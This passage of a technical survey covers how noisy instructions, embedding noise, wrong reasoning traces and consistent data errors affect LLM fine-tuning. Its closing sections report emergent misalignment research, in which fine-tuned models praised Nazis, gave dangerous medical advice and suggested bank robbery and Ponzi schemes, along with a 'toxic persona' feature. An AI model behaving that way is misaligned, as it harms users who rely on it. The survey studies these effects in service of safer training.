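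Training on noisy instructions did little harm to performance on intact prompts. On all three tests, Llama 70B's scores after training on fully perturbed instructions were within 0.5 points of its scores after clean training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* similarly found that typos and grammar errors in prompts had little effect. After training on perturbed instructions, three of the four models also produced less toxic output, and three of the four gave more truthful and informative answers.

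An extreme version of the experiment suggests why corrupted instructions do so little harm. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras trained Llama 8B on the GPT-4 answers alone, with all the words of every instruction in random order. It scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after training on intact instructions. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2 points, so the two models performed about equally well. The model apparently learned little from the word order of the instructions. Even when shuffled, the words usually make the task obvious when combined with the accompanying text and the answer.

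The effect of adding noise to the whole text also varies between models. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) tested word and character noise while training models to turn texts into vectors for clustering. The noise helped a small Llama model slightly and often made a small Qwen model worse.

### The strange GSM8K scores

On GSM8K, scores fall sharply when a quarter of the test problems are perturbed, then rise as more are perturbed. Untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9 with no perturbed problems, then 12.5, 22.9, 33.0 and 42.7 as the share rose from 25% to 100%. All four models show this pattern, both before and after fine-tuning. The study doesn't explain why scores rise when more damage to the instructions should lower them.

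A model's score on a test set that mixes intact and perturbed instructions should be close to the weighted average of its scores on each type, because it answers each problem separately. On BBH, Qwen 7B scored 66.7 on intact instructions and 54.9 on perturbed ones, which predicts 63.8, 60.8 and 57.9 for the three mixtures. The actual scores nearly matched, at 63.9, 60.8 and 57.7.

On GSM8K, the same calculation predicts a score of 70.6 for the mixture with 25% perturbed problems, but the actual score was 12.5. If the model solved the perturbed quarter at the usual rate of 42.7%, that quarter contributed 10.7 points and the intact three-quarters only 1.8, so the model solved about 2% of the intact problems. It had solved 80% when the whole test was intact.

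The most likely explanation is that the mixed GSM8K tests were assembled or scored incorrectly, so that nearly all the intact problems counted as wrong. This could happen if a format change stopped the scoring program from finding the final answer. If the tests were faulty, the three mixed GSM8K columns mostly measure the share of perturbed problems and are not evidence about robustness. The scores at 0% and 100% avoid the mixing problem, but a fault this large is a reason to be careful with them too.

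### When the damaged word carried the task

Noise can only help if the damaged prompt still determines the right answer. Suppose a training set contains the instructions "Translate the sentence into French" and "Translate the sentence into German", and deletion removes the last word of each. The two prompts are now identical but have different targets, so the input noise has become label noise. If 60% of the targets are French, a model trained with cross-entropy loss learns to answer in French 60% of the time.

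When a prompt doesn't name the language, a model can do no better than guess the more common one. Training on such prompts is harmful if the model also starts to give less weight to the language in prompts that do name one. Shuffling words can be worse than deleting them, because "Translate this French sentence into German" may end up with the languages swapped and still read like a sensible instruction.

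Damage of this kind was fairly rare in the October 2025 training sets. Only two of the six perturbations remove words regardless of their importance, and each affects a quarter of the words. If an instruction has one essential word, that word disappears from about $2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{4}$, or 8%, of the fully perturbed examples. The accompanying text will often make up for the loss. In school maths datasets, however, the prompt consists entirely of the problem, so if the price of Mara's four pens is removed, training on noisy instructions can't help the model recover the 14 euros.

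*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* illustrates this failure with four examples from Llama 70B after fully perturbed training. The model was asked which of two phrases has its adjectives in the correct order. It answered correctly when the instruction had lost its stop words and when it contained typos. It answered wrongly when "following" had replaced "correct" and when "sentence" and "order" were missing. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, since guessing between two options would be right about half the time.

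Unanswerable prompts also make models look less robust in tests than they are. Some of the 35 points that Qwen 72B lost on fully perturbed GSM8K must come from problems that no longer had a determinate answer, and even a perfectly robust model would lose those points. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by checking that their perturbed questions were still answerable.

### Noise added to embeddings

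A different approach leaves the words alone and adds noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This is much closer to Bishop's setting, because vectors can move by small distances. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, draw a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry of every embedding in a training example and multiply it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

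where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the length of each embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For 200 tokens, embeddings of length 4,096 and $\alpha = 5$, no entry moves by more than 0.0055. In a sample of 5,200 training examples, noise at the strengths used for training never moved an embedding closer to another token than to its own.

When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset in the ordinary way, GPT-4 reportedly rated its answers above those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time. With NEFTune, that share rose to 64.7%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same.

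The answers had also become almost three times as long, and GPT-4 tends to reward length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows it choosing a padded answer to a simple question in the same benchmark, AlpacaEval. But length explains only part of the gain. When Jain and colleagues forced an ordinary Llama-1 model to write answers as long as NEFTune's, its score rose only from 32.4% to 38.6%, against 62.0% with NEFTune. They also compared 140 pairs of answers blind and preferred NEFTune in 75% of the pairs that weren't ties. GPT-4 preferred it in 93% when judging the two models' answers side by side, so it probably exaggerated a real improvement.

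Part of that improvement seems to come from less memorisation. The NEFTune model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on another dataset, and it copied less of the wording of its training answers. NEFTune might also slow the memorisation of wrong answers, but Jain and colleagues didn't train on deliberately mislabelled data.

Yadav and Singh (2023), in *SymNoise*, used noise that moves every entry by the same amount, up or down at random. They trained on each example twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted, to push the model towards the same output in both cases. This raised the Alpaca score to 69.0%. They copied the figures for ordinary fine-tuning and NEFTune from Jain and colleagues instead of rerunning the experiments. At the same $\alpha$, their noise vector is also about 1.7 times as long as NEFTune's, so the gain may have little to do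 with symmetry.

Later tests found much smaller effects. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, added NEFTune to fine-tuning on 1,000 long, polished answers and scored the models against the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 6.0% to 7.9% with almost no change in answer length. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B gained 0.2 and 0.3 points. On a second benchmark of chat quality, two of the three models improved slightly and the third got worse.

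With Llama-3.1-8B, *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) again found good chat scores, partly because the answers were longer. On programming problems, which are checked automatically, the share solved within 100 attempts went from 75.5% to 75.6%. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to selected layers and reports gains on several reasoning tests when the noise strength and layers are well chosen, but with that many settings, some will beat the baseline by luck.

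NEFTune's original gain was probably large because Alpaca taught the model to give very short answers, and noise weakened that tendency. All these experiments measured answer quality, so they don't show whether noisy embeddings make a model more consistent when a user rewords a prompt.

### Harder noise and agreement between paraphrases

Adversarial training uses noise that the model handles badly, so it wastes less effort than training on random noise, which includes damage the model can already handle. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, build noisy instructions, measure how far each one distorts the original meaning, and train the model adversarially to detect and allow for the distortion. They report better results than existing methods on several language-understanding tasks. Measuring the distortion is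 sensible because it distinguishes a typo from the loss of a word that the task depends on.

Noise chosen to do the most damage doesn't always help more than random noise. In one of Jain and colleagues' comparisons, an older method that searches for the most damaging change to the embeddings raised the win rate from 62.3% to 63.5%, while NEFTune's random noise raised it to 67.5%.

Another approach trains for agreement directly. Fine-tuning on noisy instructions only encourages agreement indirectly, by pairing different wordings with suitable answers. Agreement training takes an instruction $i$ and a reworded or damaged version $i'$, and lowers the distance between the model's internal representations of them:

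$$L_{\text{agree}} = 1 - \cos\big(h(i), h(i')\big)$$

where $h$ is the representation at a chosen layer. The loss is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Used alone, it has a useless solution, which is to give every instruction the same representation. Contrastive instruction tuning, one of the methods that *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* reviews, avoids this by also pushing apart instructions that mean different things. Agreement doesn't make an answer right, of course.

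### Repairing the prompt instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and clean up the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) have the model do this itself, which they call self-denoising. The model receives the damaged instruction with a few examples of repairs and writes a corrected version. In the iterative form, it repeats this step until the instruction stops changing, up to five times, before doing the task.

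They compared self-denoising with several alternatives on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. The tasks were judging grammar, judging sentiment and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For each instruction, a search program looked for the typos or word replacements that lowered accuracy most, without touching stop words or the names of the classes. The measure is the share of accuracy lost:

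$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the intact instruction}}$$

| Method | Drop with replaced words | Drop with typos | Overall reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
| Training for matching representations | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
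| Iterative self-denoising, fine-tuned for repairs | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

Self-denoising without training removed about four-fifths of the performance drop caused by typos. It helped much less with replaced words, probably because they may not look wrong the way misspellings do. Agreement training did slightly better on these, and fine-tuning the model on repairs helped most. But the 2,900 training pairs came partly from the same collection as the test instructions, which may have favoured both trained methods. Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing words to make the instruction more predictable to a language model, but this increased the performance drop by 16%.

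The self-denoising experiments didn't include fine-tuning on noisy instructions, so we can compare the two approaches only roughly. By the same measure, fine-tuning on noisy instructions did best with Qwen 7B, where perturbing half the training instructions reduced the drop on BBH by 25% compared with clean tuning. Perturbing all of them reduced Llama 70B's drop on MMLU by 14% and Qwen 72B's drop on BBH by about 1%. Self-denoising did better than all of these, but on easier tasks and against a different kind of corruption.

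Repairing an instruction adds little computation when thousands of inputs share it, because the model has to repair it only once. In a chat, every prompt is new and needs at least one extra call to the model. The model can also wrongly change a prompt that is unusual but intact, such as a request to proofread a sentence full of deliberate typos.

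## Wrong answers in long reasoning traces

Wrong targets usually make a model worse, but long reasoning traces seem to be an exception. In several experiments, models became much better at maths after training only on traces with wrong final answers, probably because most of the steps in them are sound. Traces with right answers can also contain bad reasoning, and training on some of them seriously harms the model.

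### Training on nothing but wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 reasoning traces for each of 3,000 maths problems. A program checked each final answer against the reference answer and marked 22,222 traces as correct and 25,778 as wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of four models on either the correct or the wrong traces and tested them on five maths benchmarks.

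The models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. This figure includes problems that the models could solve before fine-tuning. Their improvement from fine-tuning was 94.7% as large as that of the models trained on correct answers. Both figures are averages over two loss functions, and the table gives the results for cross-entropy.

| Model | Before | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share of the gain kept |
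|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Llama lost about a fifth of the gain. It is the only model here from a different family than the teacher (the model that wrote the traces), but one case isn't enough to tell whether that matters. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, average scores from the two kinds of training were within about a point of each other. The pattern also held with a teacher from Google's Gemma family.

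Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learn how to work through a problem, such as by splitting it into parts and completing a long derivation. They call this the Behavioral Hypothesis. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong answers in s1K for a similar reason.

Two further experiments support the hypothesis. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained about as much from training on a few hundred problems that they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts as from training on 3,000 random problems, so learning new facts can't explain much of the gain. The Qwen3-4B base model also improved from about 13% to 34.6% on the same problems whose wrong answers it had trained on. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because each problem had almost nine wrong traces on average, and if their answers differed, there was no single wrong answer to memorise.

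The models could also sometimes solve many of the benchmark problems before fine-tuning. The Qwen3-4B base model got 19% of its attempts right, but it solved 63% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on either set, it got about 43% of its attempts right and solved about 70% of the problems at least once. Fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Flawed examples may be much worse at teaching mathematics that a model doesn't know.

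### Why one slip leaves most of a trace sound

One of the problems asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Each fraction has the form $(n+1)/n$, with $n$ running from 1 to 501, and their product cancels to 502. In the wrong trace, the teacher started counting at 2 and ended with 503/2, but it still recognized the pattern, wrote out the product and cancelled the terms correctly.

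Most of the target tokens after the slip are correct continuations of a wrong number. A product that runs from 3/2 to 503/502 does equal 503/2, so the student still learns correct cancelling from them. Only the few tokens of the slip teach something false, but a trace that contains no correction also gives the student no practice in catching slips.

The traces averaged 1,337 tokens. If ten tokens in a trace of that length are wrong, they make up 0.7% of the target, but their low probability gives them more weight in training. Suppose the student gives each wrong token a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.9. The gradients on the target tokens' logits then have a total size of $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$ for the wrong tokens and $1{,}327 \times 0.1 = 132.7$ for the rest, so the wrong tokens supply about 7% of the total. The errors also differ from trace to trace, while the working habits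 recur in nearly all of them.

If an annotator flips a one-word label from "positive" to "negative", the only token that counts towards the loss is wrong, whereas a long reasoning trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be mostly correct. A dataset in which every trace ends in a wrong answer can therefore have a much smaller proportion of wrong tokens than a sentiment dataset with 20% of its labels flipped.

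Direct checks of wrong traces fit this account. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) had two language models grade 10,000 wrong traces from each of its datasets, and most of the intermediate working was correct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on deliberately damaged traces. Wrong final answers and altered digits did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps did a lot. Shuffling leaves every sentence intact, but many no longer follow from the ones before, so the model learns bad continuations throughout the trace.

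This tolerance does not extend to bad reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write thoroughly flawed solutions, full of invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. The table gives the best accuracy Gemma-2-2B reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, during training.

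| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All correct answers | 23% |
| Ordinary attempts that ended in wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

Training only on thoroughly flawed solutions lowered the model's score below the 12% it had before fine-tuning. Ordinary wrong attempts did about as much harm as replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with nonsense.

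Wrong answers can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where the reference answer decides the reward for the whole trace. If the reference answer is wrong, a sound trace gets no reward. The model learns nothing from the problem if it never produces that wrong answer, but if it does, training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* tested both cases on the Qwen3-4B base model, which averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks before training. With 90% of the reference answers replaced by strings that the model was unlikely to produce, it still improved to 36.2%. With 90% replaced by wrong answers that the model had itself generated, it fell to 21.7%. These answers lowered the score only at an extreme noise rate, since the model still reached 35.0% with 70% replaced.

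### Harder problems, faulty checkers and extra data

Wrong traces tend to come from harder problems. A problem that the teacher solves in 15 of 16 attempts supplies 15 correct traces and one wrong one, while a problem that it solves only once supplies one correct trace and 15 wrong ones. If students learn more from hard problems, this difference in difficulty could hide some of the harm from the errors. The wrong set in the main experiment was also 16% larger than the correct one.

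Difficulty probably mattered little there, since the larger models learned as much from easy problems as from random ones. Yu and colleagues also found that many traces for each of 500 problems worked as well as a few traces for each of 16,000. But if nearly any set of traces from this teacher gives the same score, the benchmarks may not detect moderate harm from errors, which is a problem for the main result too. A better test would use one correct and one wrong trace for every problem. Chandra and colleagues did this where they could, and Gemma-2-2B scored 4 points higher on MATH when trained on the correct traces.

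The problem of difficulty is more serious in *Hint Tuning* (2026), which compared training on 1,000 traces with training on the 421 that had correct answers. It credits the wrong traces with teaching useful habits such as checking intermediate results. However, removing them discarded more than half of the data, especially long traces on hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of wrong answers from those of difficulty, length and quantity.

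Answer checkers also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer because it is written as a different but equal expression. If the checker in the main experiment had rejected 5% of the correct traces, about 1,170 of them would have ended up in the set of wrong traces. They would have made up 4.5% of that set, which is too little to explain the result.

Yu and colleagues also added wrong traces to small sets of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4% on the maths benchmarks after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% after training on those plus 2,560 wrong ones. The second run had six times as much data and, because both runs lasted 15 epochs, about six times as many training steps. The experiment shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding no traces, but a fair test of whether correctness matters would have added 2,560 correct traces instead. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes,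 SFT Memorizes"* made a similar comparison and found that additional correct traces gave about the same general reasoning scores as wrong ones. With Qwen3-1.7B, the benefit of adding wrong traces shrank as the number of correct traces grew, so wrong traces seem most useful when correct ones are scarce.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B learned more slowly when trained only on wrong traces than when trained on correct ones, but improved more on reasoning tasks outside maths. Part of the explanation could again be that the wrong traces came from harder problems.

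### Wrong model-written traces against correct human ones

Training on wrong traces sometimes works better than training on correct solutions written by people. On the GSM8K school maths problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on correct model-written ones and 40% after training on wrong model-written ones. Each training set had only 594 examples. On MATH, the model scored 17% with human solutions and 19% with wrong model-written ones. For programming, too, training on a model's wrong programs worked better than training on correct human ones.

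These comparisons change the style of the solutions as well as their correctness. The student's starting loss was 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.58 on the wrong model-written ones, so the human wording was less predictable to it. When Chandra and colleagues had a model reword the human solutions while keeping them correct, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B's new score was higher than with any of the original model-written solutions. A developer with correct but awkwardly written human solutions would therefore do better to reword them than to replace them with wrong ones.

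Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Here the same model wrote both the correct and the wrong traces. Students trained on correct traces solved 34–38% of the puzzles, compared with 16–21% for those trained on wrong traces. A wrong Countdown trace may contain correct arithmetic, but it lacks the successful search that the student is meant to learn.

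Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the opposite combination, wrong traces with right final answers. The tasks were questions about a passage. Each correct trace named the type of question and quoted the relevant facts, while each incorrect trace named a wrong type and quoted irrelevant facts. Correct traces gave higher accuracy in four of seven comparisons, and incorrect traces did in the other three.

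Incorrect traces led to higher scores than correct ones in some tests and lower scores in others, and the difference was sometimes large. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones. On questions from a search engine, it scored 20.3% with incorrect traces and 26.3% with correct ones. The larger Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct traces than with incorrect ones on the overlapping events, but it did best with no traces, at 82.9%. A student model that can answer directly from the passage doesn't need the trace, so an incorrect one may do little harm.

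Bhambri and colleagues also report that, in models trained on incorrect traces, whether a trace is correct is statistically independent of whether its answer is correct. Their test found no link, which doesn't prove that none exists. The result is unlikely to carry over to long derivations, where the answer depends on the steps.

### Better answers with more false steps

Nearly all these experiments measure only a student's final answers, so they can miss a decline in its reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* measured both. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 traces in which a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, measured by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

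Another model then checked each step of the student's traces for factual errors. The share of steps with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after fine-tuning, it rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The increase was largest in steps that propose or weigh diagnoses, where the error rate doubled from 31% to 62%.

The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the increase seems real. Two clinical experts each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and both found an increase of about 13 points.

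The student probably didn't copy most of these errors from the teacher. The judge found errors in only 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's own answers to the test questions, a smaller share than in the student's answers before fine-tuning. More likely, the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. If so, even error-free traces could lead a student to make more false statements.

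The effect isn't universal. On school science questions, the error rate stayed at about 9%. Mistral-7B, which had much less medical knowledge to begin with, improved in both its answers and its reasoning steps. The error rate of a larger student, Qwen3-32B, still rose from 22.8% to 30.6%.

Some of the damage did come from the training data. When the teacher couldn't produce enough correct traces for a question, it was shown the right option and wrote reasoning to reach it. Only 4.3% of the traces were written this way. Retraining without them cut the average increase in step errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a 500-question sample, so they accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

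### Traces written with the answer in view

Developers often give a teacher model the answer to get traces for problems that it can't solve. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B generate traces for 935 maths problems, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only traces with correct final answers and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

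| Test | Traces written without the answer | Traces written with the answer in view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The figures are means over three training runs. The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning, so training on its own ordinary traces barely changed its score, while training on the traces written with the answer visible lowered it severely. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both sets covered the same problems. Length can't explain it either, because training on ordinary traces cut to the length of the others still gave 95.0%.

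The teacher stated the answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of traces when it could see the answer, compared with 26.6% when it could not. Cross-entropy loss then trains the student to state an answer before working it out. The teacher can do this reliably because the answer is in its prompt, but the student can only guess. When Lee and colleagues took the traces with early answers and deleted only the line that first stated the answer, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. The student also had more trouble finishing, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% after ordinary training.

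Most of the harm came from asking the teacher to reason towards the answer. When the teacher could see the answer but was told to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end, the drop in the MATH-500 score shrank from 16.2 to 4.3 points. With more neutral instructions, the drop was about 1 point.

Many pipelines show the teacher the answer only for problems it has failed, which does less damage. In a replica of this approach, 45.8% of the traces came from a teacher that had seen the answer, and accuracy fell by 4.0 points. Across eight models trained on their own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger in models that moved the answer further toward the start of the trace when they could see it.

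Students lost about 9 points on programming tests, even though every program in their training data had passed its tests. Their scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science did not fall measurably. This fits the medical audit, where traces written with the answer in view made the steps less accurate while exam scores kept rising.

### What a filter on final answers removes

Filtering on final answers removes traces in which an error led to a wrong answer. This is clearly worthwhile for tasks like Countdown, where student models trained on correct traces solved about twice as many puzzles. It also removes most traces with thoroughly flawed maths, because invented formulas seldom produce the right number. The benefit is much smaller for ordinary attempts by a competent teacher model, at most 2.5 points in the main experiment with cross-entropy. The filter also discards many of the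 traces on hard problems.

The filter can't catch errors that cancel out, as in the faulty solution to the pen problem. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from each of two models and judged four from one model and two from the other to be fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain rules. It counted some choices twice and missed others, but still reached the correct total of nine.

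Lucky answers are much more common in multiple-choice data than in data with open numerical answers, where a guess is almost never right. If a teacher knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, about 10 guesses will be right, so about one in seven of the traces that pass the filter will end in a guessed answer.

The filter also cannot detect that a teacher saw the answer, because the final answer is then correct by design. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the answer out of the prompt, or at least record which traces came from a teacher that saw it. Discarding traces that state the answer early helps only partly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.9% to about 85%, which was still 10 points below the accuracy achieved by training on traces written without the answer.

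## Consistent errors and the wider behaviour they teach

A filter that checks training examples one at a time can also miss a consistent error, which a model can learn as a rule. In experiments with deliberately bad data, models that learned such a rule sometimes behaved harmfully on unrelated subjects too. Adding correct data often hid this behaviour from standard tests without removing it. It is much less certain that honest mistakes can cause such behaviour.

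### Why consistent errors add up

Suppose 400 shopping problems in a training set have wrong answers, and each one pushes the model's weights equally hard. If the pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about $\sqrt{400}$, or 20, times as long as a single push. If all 400 answers leave out the extra charge, the pushes largely share a direction, and their sum can be up to 400 times as long as a single push.

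A model trained with cross-entropy loss reproduces the label shares among prompts that it can't tell apart, but it can easily tell a shopping problem from a geometry problem. If a share $P(c)$ of the training examples belongs to topic $c$, and the noise rate within that topic is $\eta_c$, the overall noise rate is

$$\eta = \sum_c P(c)\,\eta_c$$

If a topic makes up 2% of the data and all its answers are wrong, it adds only 2 percentage points to η, far below the $(K-1)/K$ limit for uniform noise, but the ideal model still gets every question on that topic wrong. Adding correct examples from other topics lowers $P(c)$, and therefore η, but doesn't change $\eta_c$. The same is true of errors that occur only in one format, such as a template or a style of wording.

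Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with consistent ones. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the right solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong solution that his error generator could produce. A network that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, so it did not favour the right solutions.

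The preference for correct solutions was modest even with random errors, and smaller networks didn't have it at all. The networks did slightly prefer correct solutions to one false rule of a different kind, which corrupted only the first multiplication. They also had no earlier training, and a pretrained model that can already multiply may take longer to learn a false rule.

### Rules tied to a topic or a format

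A model can learn a bad rule even from correct training examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 and published with all its training data. Developers usually assemble such data from many datasets, each with its own style. Murray and colleagues searched for odd behaviour in the model and traced it to patterns in about 940,000 SFT examples.

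| Pattern in the training data | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|
| About 250 answers reject a false claim about an inventor, such as James Watt inventing the airplane | It also rejects true claims, such as Benjamin Franklin inventing the lightning rod |
| The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | It sometimes answers formally worded questions with code nobody asked for |
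| In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX (code for typesetting formulas) and 65% of answers use a Python algebra tool | Adding LaTeX to a problem makes it use the tool 50% more often, although it has no access to the tool and can only invent the output |
| Data-extraction tasks with a distinctive layout ask for one-word answers | It answers logic questions in that layout with 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy falls by 14% |

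The inventor questions make up fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the examples, and every answer to them is right, but the data contains too few true claims in the same form. Murray and colleagues confirmed this cause by retraining the model with some of the rejections removed, or with questions containing true claims added. Either change made it reject fewer true facts. For the layout effect, they had only a comparison with another model, Qwen2-7B, whose accuracy hardly changed.

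These are cases of brittleness, and commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, output "no" and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Its training data isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can trace the cause.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona account

Fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow area can also cause harmful behaviour across many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

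Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, although part of the difference may come from the grading, which excluded absurd replies as incoherent.

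To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotes from morally questionable characters, and they named it the toxic persona feature. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

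The persona account attributes this to the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A reckless character is more likely than a careful one to give the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. This also strengthens the character's views and habits on other subjects.

The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature can cause misaligned behaviour, but they don't show that fine-tuning works through this feature alone. Wang and colleagues found nine other features that affected misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Some researchers distrust the whole approach, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the effect by how models generalise from their training data, without treating the models like people.

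Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce a similar rate of misaligned answers, which is a problem for any explanation in which the model learns a bad character. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports 5.9% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after scatological ones, compared with a published rate of 4.0% for insecure code. But only 918 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on aesthetic preferences were coherent, so fine-tuning had probably damaged it in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from such damage, and that measured rates depend on the judge and the scoring threshold.

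### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas with code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The model therefore seems to change internally at error rates well below those at which a test of its answers detects misalignment.

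A simplified version of the persona account shows how such thresholds could arise. Suppose a reckless character is $a$ times as likely as a careful one to give a typical wrong answer in the data, and a careful character is $b$ times as likely to give a typical right answer. If a share $f$ of the answers is wrong, the data favour the reckless character when

$$f \log a > (1-f)\log b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f > \frac{\log b}{\log a + \log b}$$

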